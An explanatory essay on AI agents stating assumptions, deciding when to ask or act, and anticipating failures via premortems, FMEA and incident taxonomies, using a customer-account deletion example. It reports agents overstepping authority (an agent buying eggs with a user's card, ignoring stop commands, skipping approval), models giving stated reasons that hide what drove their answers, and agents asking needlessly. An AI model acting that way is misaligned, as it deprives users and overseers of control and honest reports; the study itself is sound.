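Assumptions about a particular request belong in the agent's plan, where the user can correct them before anything changes. For example, an agent asked to delete inactive accounts could write that it takes "inactive" to mean no login since last October, that this selects 3,412 accounts, and that it will delete them permanently. It would also help to give the definition it rejected, such as no purchase in the same period, and how many accounts that would select.

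Showing an alternative matters because a definition can seem reasonable on its own. In a study by He and colleagues, plausible plans misled people about when to trust an agent, and "no login for twelve months" is a plausible rule. When the employee sees two definitions with different totals, they have to ask which customers account for the difference. Whether the agent should then wait for an answer or go ahead depends on how serious a mistake would be.

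Dewar and colleagues' test of importance can keep such a list short. The agent could work out how the result would change if each assumption were false, and list only the assumptions that would make a substantial difference. If measuring twelve months from the first of the month instead of from today changes the total by three accounts, the employee does not need to know. The test works only for alternatives the agent has thought of, so an agent that has never considered payments will not calculate what difference they make.

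### Interfaces that make choices visible

Users may also see an AI system's assumptions only in its output, after the system has chosen what to include. Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) argue in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* that existing guidelines start too late. For example, Amershi and colleagues advise designers to make an AI system's actions easy to dismiss or correct, but people must first notice a choice and have enough context to judge whether it is right for them. Glassman and colleagues call an interface AI-resilient if it lets people do both without much extra effort.

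Omissions are especially hard to notice. If a summary leaves out a detail that would have changed a judge's view of a case, the judge can find that detail only by reading the long document the summary was meant to replace.

Glassman ran into this problem when she searched Google for how the chance of having fraternal twins varies with the mother's age. An AI-generated answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women in several age groups over 35. A second automatic answer seemed to confirm these figures, but both answers had taken them from the same web page. She opened the page and found that the figures covered only women who had used assisted reproductive technology, where doctors often transfer more than one embryo. The page also gave an even higher rate for women under 35, which both answers had left out. Someone who read only the answers would probably have assumed that the rate was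 lower for younger women, perhaps without noticing the assumption.

Another search went better because the answers disagreed. Two quoted recommendations for folate in pregnancy differed tenfold, so Glassman opened both sources and found that the second applied only to pregnancies at higher risk of a neural tube defect. She had not known that the recommended dose depended on risk, so the disagreement exposed an assumption in her question as well as in the answers. Two different account totals might do the same for the office employee.

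Designers often try to solve this by having the AI explain itself or report how confident it is. Glassman and colleagues object that an explanation may not contain the context a person needs to overrule the system, and that a confidence estimate does not protect people when the system is confidently wrong. Asking the AI to highlight its own doubtful choices has the same weakness. A second AI system that checks the first may catch more errors, but its choices need checking too.

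Glassman and colleagues prefer designs that keep the raw material in view. Their main example is a reading tool that Gu developed as an alternative to automatic summaries. It shows the full text but fades the words the AI rates as less important, so readers can skim the rest and still read the faded words if they want to. Glassman and colleagues say that people read faster with it and understand just as much, and they consider it the only interface that fully meets their definition. The rest of their argument relies on worked examples such as the Google searches, so the evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for a general solution.

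Programmers already have something similar in the diff, which shows exactly which lines a proposed change would add or remove. Cohoon gives it as an example of helping users foresee the consequences of an action. She also passes on usability specialist Jakob Nielsen's advice to show people whatever representation best helps them judge what the AI produced. For the accounts, this could be a table of the affected customers, sorted by most recent payment so that the worst mistakes appear at the top. The interface could also mark "12 months" and "login" as values the agent chose, and let the employee change either one and watch the table update.

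Sorting by payment works only if the designer thought of payments. Showing a few random accounts avoids that problem, but with 260 recent payers among 3,412 accounts, a sample of ten would miss all of the payers about 45% of the time. A sample of 40 would miss them all only about 4% of the time, but the employee would have to read 40 rows.

### Long lists go unread

If an agent attached twenty assumptions to every task, employees would soon learn to scroll past the list, even though they could change a definition and get a different result. People have long ignored disclosures. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen studied the browsing records of visitors to 90 online software companies, and reported in 2014 that only one or two of every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because shoppers cannot negotiate a licence and so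 have little reason to read it.

A long list of assumptions can also serve the company better than its customers, because if the clean-up goes wrong, a manager can point out that the employee approved the relevant assumption.

Dewar and colleagues faced the same problem even with planners, who are paid to read such lists. They consider 2,000 assumptions clearly too many, and advise shortening a list by counting an assumption as important only if it has greater consequences. They also warn against cutting too early, because the most dangerous assumptions are judgements that an organisation has come to treat as facts, which are easy to dismiss as obvious. Their solution is for planners to keep the long list and involve senior people in deciding what to drop. In the office, an engineer could keep the full list and check the assumptions about the world, so that the employee sees only the two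 or three that depend on what the company wants.

### Stated reasons may not be the real ones

The agent's account of its assumptions may also be wrong. A language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

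In a related 2025 test, researchers at Anthropic gave hints about the answers to models that write out their reasoning before answering. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the rates may have changed. Still, an agent that says it chose twelve months because this is standard practice may have chosen it for another reason, such as an example in an old file.

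For this reason, a statement that someone can compare with the agent's actions is more useful than an account of its motives. The employee needs to know that the command will select accounts only by the twelve-month rule, not why the agent chose twelve months. An engineer can ensure that the database command follows this rule by having the agent enter its definition in a form, from which an ordinary program builds the command. The definition on the screen then determines which accounts are deleted.

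## When should an AI ask, and when should it assume and go on?

An agent that has worked out its assumptions can ask the user to confirm them, or it can start work. Asking takes the user's time, while starting without an answer risks doing the wrong thing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a method for weighing that time against that risk, and the method still applies to today's agents.

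### Horvitz's threshold for acting

In the 1990s, some researchers wanted software agents that would act for people, while others wanted better tools that people would operate themselves. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wanted to combine the two, so that either the person or the software could take the next step. He called such interfaces mixed-initiative and proposed twelve principles for them. Four concern what the software should do when it is unsure what the user wants:

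- It should weigh the costs and benefits of acting, given how likely it is that the user wants the action.
- It should ask about the most important uncertainties, but count the cost of bothering someone needlessly.
- It should keep the cost of wrong guesses low, for example by making them easy to dismiss.
- It should do less, but do it correctly, when it is too unsure to do the whole job.

The others cover matters such as timing, good manners and learning from the user.

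Horvitz applied the principles in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it could not identify a day, it showed the most likely week instead of guessing a day.

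The choice between acting and doing nothing has four possible outcomes, because LookOut may or may not act and the user may or may not want it to. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are:

- acting: *p* × U(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × U(act, unwanted)
- doing nothing: *p* × U(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × U(nothing, unwanted)

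Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, U(act, wanted) − U(nothing, wanted), and let *C* be the harm of acting when the user does not want it, U(nothing, unwanted) − U(act, unwanted). Acting and doing nothing have equal expected utility when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*C*, so acting is better when *p* is above the threshold *C* / (*B* + *C*).

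Suppose that opening the calendar saves 30 seconds for a user who wants it and wastes 10 seconds for one who doesn't. LookOut should then open it whenever the chance that the user wants it is above 10 / (30 + 10), or 25%, even if the user probably doesn't. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted calendar wastes 90 seconds, the threshold rises to 75%. A user in a hurry loses more when LookOut fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

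Asking is a third choice. If a question takes 3 seconds and always gets a correct answer, asking gains the user an average of 30*p* − 3 seconds, compared with 40*p* − 10 for acting and 0 for doing nothing. LookOut should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 10%, ask when it is between 10% and 70%, and act when it is above 70%. If the question took more than 7.5 seconds, asking would never be the best choice. LookOut let users set the two thresholds.

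### Three policies for the customer accounts

The office employee has already requested the clean-up, so the agent cannot simply do nothing. It can go on silently with its own definition of "inactive", ask first, or state its assumption and go on. The following figures are invented, but they show what the choice depends on:

- The agent's definition is right with a probability of 0.9.
- A wrong definition costs 60 minutes if someone finds it late and 10 minutes if the employee finds it at once.
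- Asking costs 3 minutes and settles the matter.
- A stated assumption costs half a minute to read, and the employee checks it 80% of the time.

If the agent deletes the accounts for good, any mistake costs 600 minutes, however soon someone finds it.

| Policy | Calculation for recoverable accounts | Expected cost, recoverable | Expected cost, deleted for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on silently | 0.1 × 60 | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |
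| Ask first | 3 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| State the assumption and go on | 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60) | 2.5 minutes | 60.5 minutes |

Stating the assumption and going on is slightly better than asking when deleted accounts can be recovered, but it is the worst policy when deletion is permanent, because the employee spends half a minute reading about a mistake that nobody can undo.

The best policy also depends on how likely the agent is to be right. If deleted accounts can be recovered, the agent should ask when it is less than 87.5% likely to be right, state its assumption and go on when it is between 87.5% and 98.75% likely, and go on without comment above that. If deletion is permanent, it should ask unless it is more than 99.5% likely to be right.

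The difference between 2.5 minutes for stating the assumption and 3 minutes for asking is too small to rely on, since it depends on the employee checking 80% of the time. If the employee checks less than 70% of the time, asking is faster. A check also counts only if the employee notices a wrong definition. If they noticed only as often as the testers in Anthropic's trial refused the dangerous command, which was less than 14% of the time, stating the assumption would take 5.8 minutes, hardly better than going on silently.

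The calculation also depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. If the agent is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time, going on silently loses 24 minutes on average and stating the assumption loses 8.5. Asking still loses 3, so an agent with unreliable confidence should ask more often than its estimates suggest.

Asking can also fail to settle the matter, because the employee may answer in a hurry or misunderstand the question. If that leaves a wrong definition in place 5% of the time, the average time lost by asking is 6 minutes when accounts are recoverable and 33 minutes when deletion is permanent. Keeping accounts recoverable therefore helps even if the agent always asks.

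The 3 minutes are also a simplification, because they cover only the employee's attention. If the employee has gone home, the agent may have to wait until morning. Meanwhile, it can draw up the list of accounts, which follows Horvitz's advice to do less but do it correctly. Not asking saves the employee a few minutes, but the subscriber loses her account if the agent guesses wrong. An agent that minimises only its user's time will therefore ask too rarely.

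### Do agents notice when a request is unclear?

An agent that doesn't notice a second possible meaning has no reason to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested software agents on 500 problem reports from public Python projects. Human reviewers had already judged that the reports contained enough information to solve the problems, and each report came with tests to check whether a repair worked.

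The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, replace each report with a short summary that was too vague to work from. The summaries kept specific terms but dropped details such as code snippets and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report and a list of the files that needed changing. If an agent asked about anything else, GPT-4o replied that it did not have the information.

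In one experiment, six models attempted the tasks with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus answers from the simulated user. In the version with answers, the instructions told the models that the user had more details and that they should ask for them. All six did significantly better with answers than with the summary alone, with relative improvements of up to 74%. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

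Going ahead without answers sometimes worked too. Given a report on how software should interpret two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder relied on its knowledge of technical standards and made a correct repair. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that such successes may be partly because the tasks appeared in the models' training data.

Another experiment tested whether agents noticed the missing details. For each task, the agent received either the full report or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The instructions ranged from neutral (ask if anything is unclear) to strong (your success depends on having all the details). In the table, "needless questions" is the share of full reports where the agent asked, and "missed questions" is the share of summaries where it did not.

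| Model | Needless, neutral instructions | Missed, neutral instructions | Needless, strong instructions | Missed, strong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

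Strong instructions improved Claude Sonnet 4 on both measures, but they made Llama ask about almost everything and Deepseek ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it is a much better programmer than Llama. These are poor results for a test that should have been easy, since the summaries left out more technical detail than vague reports written by real people usually do. However, the experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed any asked later.

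When they had to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder averaged about six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they obtained similar amounts of information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Deepseek often asked about technical details that a user would not know. In the office, the agent could look up which accounts have recent payments before asking what "inactive" means, which would help it ask a better question.

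Newer models also differ widely in how often they ask the user for missing details. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of simulated workplace tasks, with details missing and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. By then, an agent cleaning up a database could already have deleted thousands of accounts.

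An AI that rarely asks is not always at fault, because some missing details are harmless. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* distinguishes these from details whose absence makes the task fail and those whose absence leads to a valid result the user did not intend. The meaning of "inactive", which the agent defined itself, is a detail of the last kind.

Other tests suggest that agents tend to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one in which ten language models asked too few clarifying questions, especially as conversations went on. In another test, agents tended to invent missing details that a tool required instead of asking for them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a benchmark called CAR-bench, on which leading models handled ambiguous requests consistently less than half the time because they acted too early. In everyday use, agents do sometimes ask for clarification,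 as Claude Code does.

Scores on these tests depend partly on what the researchers count as a mistake. *LHAW* (2026), a test that removes information from long tasks, flags an agent for "false confidence" if it states an assumption without asking for confirmation. An office agent that states its definition and archives the accounts would therefore fail, even though it followed the policy that came out best in the calculation. An agent trained to do well on such a test might ask too often. *AgentAbstain* guards against this by pairing tasks in which the agent should act with similar ones in which it should not, so an agent cannot do well by never acting.

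### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both treat whether to ask or go on as a matter of judgement.

In February 2025 the Model Spec included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (listed in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) describes an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, OpenAI says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask as appropriate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that agents should fill in details missing from an instruction while controlling side effects.

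OpenAI last revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes mention no change to the advice on clarifying questions, although they refer to unspecified small edits. The advice on false premises matters here because a user's request may contain a wrong assumption, as in "delete the old accounts, since nobody pays for them any more". An agent with access to the payment records should check that claim before asking anything.

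Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says the model should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. The model should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". The constitution also lists behaviours that would make Claude annoying and less useful, including checking in or asking clarifying questions more than necessary on simple agentic tasks.

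OpenAI's guideline explicitly includes stating assumptions, and its desktop example is close to Horvitz's method because the decision to ask depends on the action at stake. Anthropic's passages put more weight on interpreting the request well and avoiding needless questions. In practice, the two approaches could lead to the same behaviour. An agent following either should ask before permanently deleting the accounts, provided it notices that "inactive" has more than one meaning.

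Written rules also do not show how a model behaves. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, but the tests use only text and do not yet cover agents, so they cannot show whether a model would ask before running a deletion command.

### Asking too often

If a company tries to solve the problem by telling its agents to ask whenever they have any doubt, even a modest rate of needless questions adds up, because most requests are clear enough. Suppose that 10 of an employee's 100 requests are unclear, and that agents ask at the rates Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured under strong instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 would ask about eight of the unclear requests and about three of the 90 clear ones. Llama 3.1 70B would ask about nine of the unclear requests and about 84 of the clear ones. The employee would soon answer Llama's questions without thinking, and might miss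 the one about the paying subscribers.

Before asking, an agent should check whether it can find the answer itself and whether the answer would change what it does. It should also choose a good time to ask. Horvitz recorded how long people spent reading a message before they opened the calendar, and found that they took longer with longer messages, up to a point. His LookOut system used this to wait until the user was likely to be ready. An agent could save its minor questions and ask them together at a natural break, as long as it takes no action that depends on the answers before then.

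Better instructions are not enough to make models ask at the right times. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by prompts either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training may be part of the cause. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, and much less to judge when they need to ask one.

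Li, Wu and Meng use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and learns from the scores they receive. One score rewards useful questions. A separate model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the score is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. A reply that changes nothing scores 0. Another score rewards or penalises the model depending on whether the original query was ambiguous, which teaches it when to ask.

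This method needs training examples with known correct answers and labels that show which queries are ambiguous. These labels do not show how much harm a mistake would do, so an unclear request to archive accounts would count the same as an unclear request to delete them permanently. Developers could instead score an agent in minutes, as in the office calculation, counting 3 minutes against it for a question, 60 for a reversible mistake and 600 for an irreversible one. They would then have to estimate these figures for many kinds of work, and the agent could learn bad habits if the estimates were wrong.

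*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a more sparing approach, in which a trained component asks a specific question only after an agent's attempt to use a tool fails because information is missing. This should avoid many needless questions, but it would not help with the customer accounts, because the deletion would succeed under either definition of "inactive".

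Without waiting for better training, an office could require the agent to get an answer about its definition before any permanent deletion, but let it state its assumptions and go on when it archives accounts. The agent also needs a rule for when nobody answers. LookOut waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without acting. Not acting is also the right default for a permanent deletion, since an employee who hasn't answered may be at lunch and hasn't agreed to it.

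## How can a team find likely failures in advance?

A team will set a default for unanswered questions only if someone realises beforehand that the employee might be at lunch. Planning for failure starts with finding such problems while they are still easy to fix. A team can imagine that its project has already failed, work through the project one step at a time, or start from failures that are common in similar systems.

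### The premortem

A premortem is an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes it like this:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too tactful to mention.
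4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going until the leader has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein argues that a premortem helps because people are reluctant to voice doubts while a project is being planned. In an ordinary review, someone who points out a flaw may seem disloyal, but in a premortem finding flaws is the task. He describes a project to give military planners new software. One man had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting, but in the premortem he wrote that the software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut already, but had been reluctant to mention it.

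Before the office lets an agent clean up customer accounts, the manager could ask staff to imagine that it is March and the company has spent a week apologising to customers, then write down what went wrong. Someone from billing might write that the agent deleted people who were still paying. The employee who approves the agent's requests might write, "I had thirty of these that afternoon and stopped reading them." Few people would volunteer that in a normal meeting, particularly about something they haven't done yet.

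The evidence most often quoted for premortems is weaker than it sounds. It comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, or imagining that an event has already happened. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the study found that people came up with about 30% more reasons but did not assess the quality of those reasons. A team that would have thought of ten reasons might therefore think of thirteen, and the extra three could all be useless. Klein, however, cites the study and writes that prospective hindsight improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

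Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins presented a more direct test at the 2010 conference on Information Systems for Crisis Response and Management (ISCRAM). They had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others wrote a critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or used none of these techniques. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than any other method, with about twice the effect of either kind of list, according to Collins. That is useful if a team is overconfident, but the experiment measured people's confidence in the plan, and a premortem would presumably have reduced their confidence in a good plan too.

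A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, comes closer to measuring whether the reasons are any good. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams, some of which used a premortem and others brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, a scenario taken from a real project. A panel that did not know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding the serious problems that the people on the real project had missed.

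A little evidence comes from plans that people went on to carry out. *Improving Planning*, a thesis on premortems, reports an experiment in which 52 army cadets completed six field exercises under time pressure. Half used premortems and half used a standard military method, and the premortem teams committed fewer fouls. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American government energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that the premortems had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. Practitioners who already recommended the method conducted this review, so it carries less weight than the experiments.

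People may also blame the wrong things. Across three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total, Gandhi (2021) reports that premortems reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. Participants were thinking individually about their own prospects, and colleagues might be quicker to point out each other's faults. But a team could easily fill its list with reasons like "the vendor changed the model" and leave out "we never tested it on our own data". The leader could ask everyone to include at least one reason that would be their own fault.

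Even a good list of likely failures also has no effect unless someone acts on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, which came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to address them. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, for example because they had too many levels, but surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

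Some organisations have reasons not to write the list down. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in the American government, warn that the results may leak to the press or Congress, and that participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. But without a record, nobody can later check whether the team dealt with a warning. A company planning to give an agent access to its customer data probably needs the record more than the secrecy.

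### Failure mode and effects analysis

A premortem depends on what the team happens to think of. Failure mode and effects analysis, which the American military developed in the late 1940s, is more systematic. The team lists every step of a process, how each could go wrong, and what would happen if it did. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A 10 for detection means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a number up to 1,000 and deals with the highest numbers first.

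Here are some rows for the customer accounts, with invented scores:

| Step | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee approves the list | The employee has stopped reading requests | A bad list goes through | 8 | 7 | 8 | 448 |
| The agent interprets the request | It counts paying subscribers as inactive | Subscribers lose their accounts | 8 | 6 | 7 | 336 |
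| The agent reads login dates | The dates leave out the phone app | Daily users lose their accounts | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| The agent emails customers | It sends the same warning twice | Customers are annoyed | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |
| The agent deletes the accounts | It deletes the backups as well | Nobody can restore anything | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

The method treats approving the list as a step like any other, so the team has to consider the person as part of the process. Comparing rows also helps. A team that trusts the employee to notice missing subscribers might give the second failure a 3 for difficulty of detection instead of a 7, lowering its product from 336 to 144. But the first row lists the possibility that the employee is not reading, so the team cannot count on that check. The results of Anthropic's trial also suggest that a high score is more realistic.

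The last two rows show a well-known flaw in the method. Losing the backups is a catastrophe, but it scores 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 and ranks below a duplicate email, which scores 4 × 8 × 5 = 160. Severity ratings only rank failures, so a failure rated 10 can be thousands of times worse than one rated 4, but multiplying the ratings counts it as two and a half times as bad.

Estimates of the actual losses can reverse the ranking. Suppose that losing the backups costs $1 million and happens in one clean-up out of 1,000, while duplicate emails cost $500 and happen in one out of five. The average loss per clean-up is then $1,000 for the backups and $100 for the emails. A team rarely knows these figures, but it can deal with every failure of severity 9 or 10 first, whatever the product of its ratings. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the product with a table of priorities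 that puts severity first.

The scores are also guesses. If one engineer persuades the others that losing the backups would be harder to detect than they assumed, and its detection score goes from 5 to 9, its product rises to 180 and it ranks above the emails. The discussion may be more useful than the final ranking.

### Testing failures before the system exists

Both methods need people who can think of the failures, and many teams that build AI products don't look for them early. For *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook* (2021), Hong, Fourney and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked on language products at a large technology company. The interviewees often built no early prototypes, or tested only cases where everything went well, because they lacked tools and time.

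Hong and colleagues responded with a tool that Microsoft now offers as the HAX Playbook. A team answers a few questions about the system it plans to build, and the tool lists ways people's interactions with that system are likely to succeed or fail. It can do this before the system exists because, as Microsoft's *HAX Playbook* explains, AI models simplify the world, so some of their failures are foreseeable. The team can export the scenarios to its project tracker, so that someone has to fix or test each one before release.

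The Playbook also advises teams on how to simulate failures cheaply. For example, a company planning a chatbot for account questions could have an employee type the chatbot's replies. When a customer asks how to pause a subscription, the employee deliberately explains how to cancel it. The designers then watch whether the customer notices the mistake and can get back to the right answer. This tests the human part of the team as well as the design, before the company pays for a model.

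Hong and colleagues' evaluation suggests that the tool could encourage teams to consider failures as well as ideal cases, give them a standard way of describing failures, and help designers, engineers and data scientists discuss them. This evidence concerns how teams plan and does not show whether their products fail less often. The tool is still a preview for language products such as chatbots and text prediction. Other developers can extend it, but it would currently give an office little help with an agent that deletes database records.

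A colleague pretending to be an AI will also make different mistakes from a real AI. In *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) note that such simulations tend to be too optimistic. They interviewed ten designers, researchers and product managers and found that few looked for failures early. Several released a first version quickly and learned about failures from customer complaints and error logs.

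Their tool, fAIlureNotes, lets designers test an existing image-recognition model themselves. Someone designing a language-learning app might imagine a tourist in a German city or an immigrant in a supermarket, choose a photograph that person could take, and mark the objects the model should recognise. The tool runs the model, compares the results with the designer's marks and sorts the differences into types of failure. It can also generate pictures for cases where the designer has no photographs. In an evaluation with practitioners, it worked better than interactive model cards for judging how a model would perform in a particular setting.

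The same approach would suit the office agent. The team could fill a copy of the database with 50 invented customers and decide beforehand which accounts the agent should remove. The customers should include a subscriber who pays every month but never logs in, and a school that is quiet every August. Running the agent on this copy would quickly show how it interprets "inactive", but only for the kinds of customer the team had thought to include.

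### Learning from other people's failures

Records of past incidents can suggest cases that a team would not have thought of. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the label "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the original news reports and kept 695. They excluded cases that did not involve an agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

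The search missed some relevant cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had left out and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that the databases contain roughly 230 more relevant cases. But all 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions probably affect the counts more than the categories.

To create the categories, two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped similar descriptions and revised the groups more than sixteen times. They identified 12 types of failure across three stages, which they adapted from the phases that Amershi and colleagues used for Microsoft's guidelines. An incident could belong to several types. The researchers also recorded whether the user took part in each of the system's actions (low autonomy) or the agent took the lead (high autonomy). Their definition of an agent is broad, so many of the 453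 low-autonomy cases involve chatbots and voice assistants.

The last column of this table applies each type to the customer accounts.

| Stage | Type of failure | Cases | High autonomy | How it could happen in the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 | Customers think a member of staff wrote the agent's email |
| | Unclear provenance | 224 | 40 | The employee can't tell whether anyone checked the list |
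| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | The employee can't see which accounts the agent is deleting |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | The employee can't pause the clean-up |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | The agent deletes old invoices too |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | Nobody notices until subscribers complain |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | The deletion finishes before anyone can react |
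| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 | The agent continues after the employee tells it to stop |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 | The backups are gone as well |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 | The agent gradually treats more customers as inactive |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 | The agent uses permission for one clean-up to do another |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 | The employee no longer checks the agent's work |

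A team could go through these rows in an afternoon. It makes sense to hold the premortem first, because people who have just read a list of 12 failures may find it harder to think of others. The team should not use the counts to decide which rows get attention. The counts reflect what journalists and the public reported, and Wang and colleagues warn that they do not show how common each failure is.

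### What a test of the model alone would miss

Developers often test an agent by giving a model risky tasks and scoring what it does. This can reveal whether the model goes beyond its instructions or ignores a command to stop. But the way the company set up the agent determines whether the employee could see the list, had time to react or could restore the accounts. Testing the model alone would miss limited visibility, the lack of time to intervene and most failures of repair. It would also miss permissions that last too long and people who come to depend on the agent, because both develop over weeks or months of use.

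In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen with his card. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that could only report its findings would have returned a list. They propose varying the setup while keeping the model and the task the same. For each type of failure, they also propose asking whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone it, and who else it would have harmed. The office could run its agent once with permission to delete and once with permission only to archive, or show one employee the raw command and another the number of paying customers.

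But they go too far in arguing that model tests don't detect when an agent simply misreads an ordinary request. For example, the test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues identified models that overlooked missing details. A company can use such results to choose a model and then test its own setup.

The approval step can also fail. Wang and colleagues describe agents that skip it or inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, and setups that have no approval step for the one action that matters. Reviewers can also start approving actions without checking them. The paper's clearest example of lapsed supervision is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his final trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings.

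Incident records make it hard to tell whether an approver had stopped reading requests. A news report will say that an agent deleted a database, but seldom whether someone approved the action without reading the request. Neither of the two incident databases records whether there was an approval step, or how many actions the agent had taken since a person was last involved. A team therefore has to look for this failure deliberately. In a premortem, the leader could announce that the agent asked for permission, the employee granted it, and the result was a disaster. The team would then have to explain why a sensible colleague approved the request.

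### Failures that nobody imagined

Premortems and failure mode analysis can find only failures that participants can imagine, and incident lists include only those that someone has noticed and reported. OpenAI's researchers did not expect their test agents to build a message board, and another hour of discussion probably would not have led them to predict it. Wang and colleagues had no cases of agents acting for people with conflicting interests, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's, and they think their 12 types are most likely to fall short in such cases.

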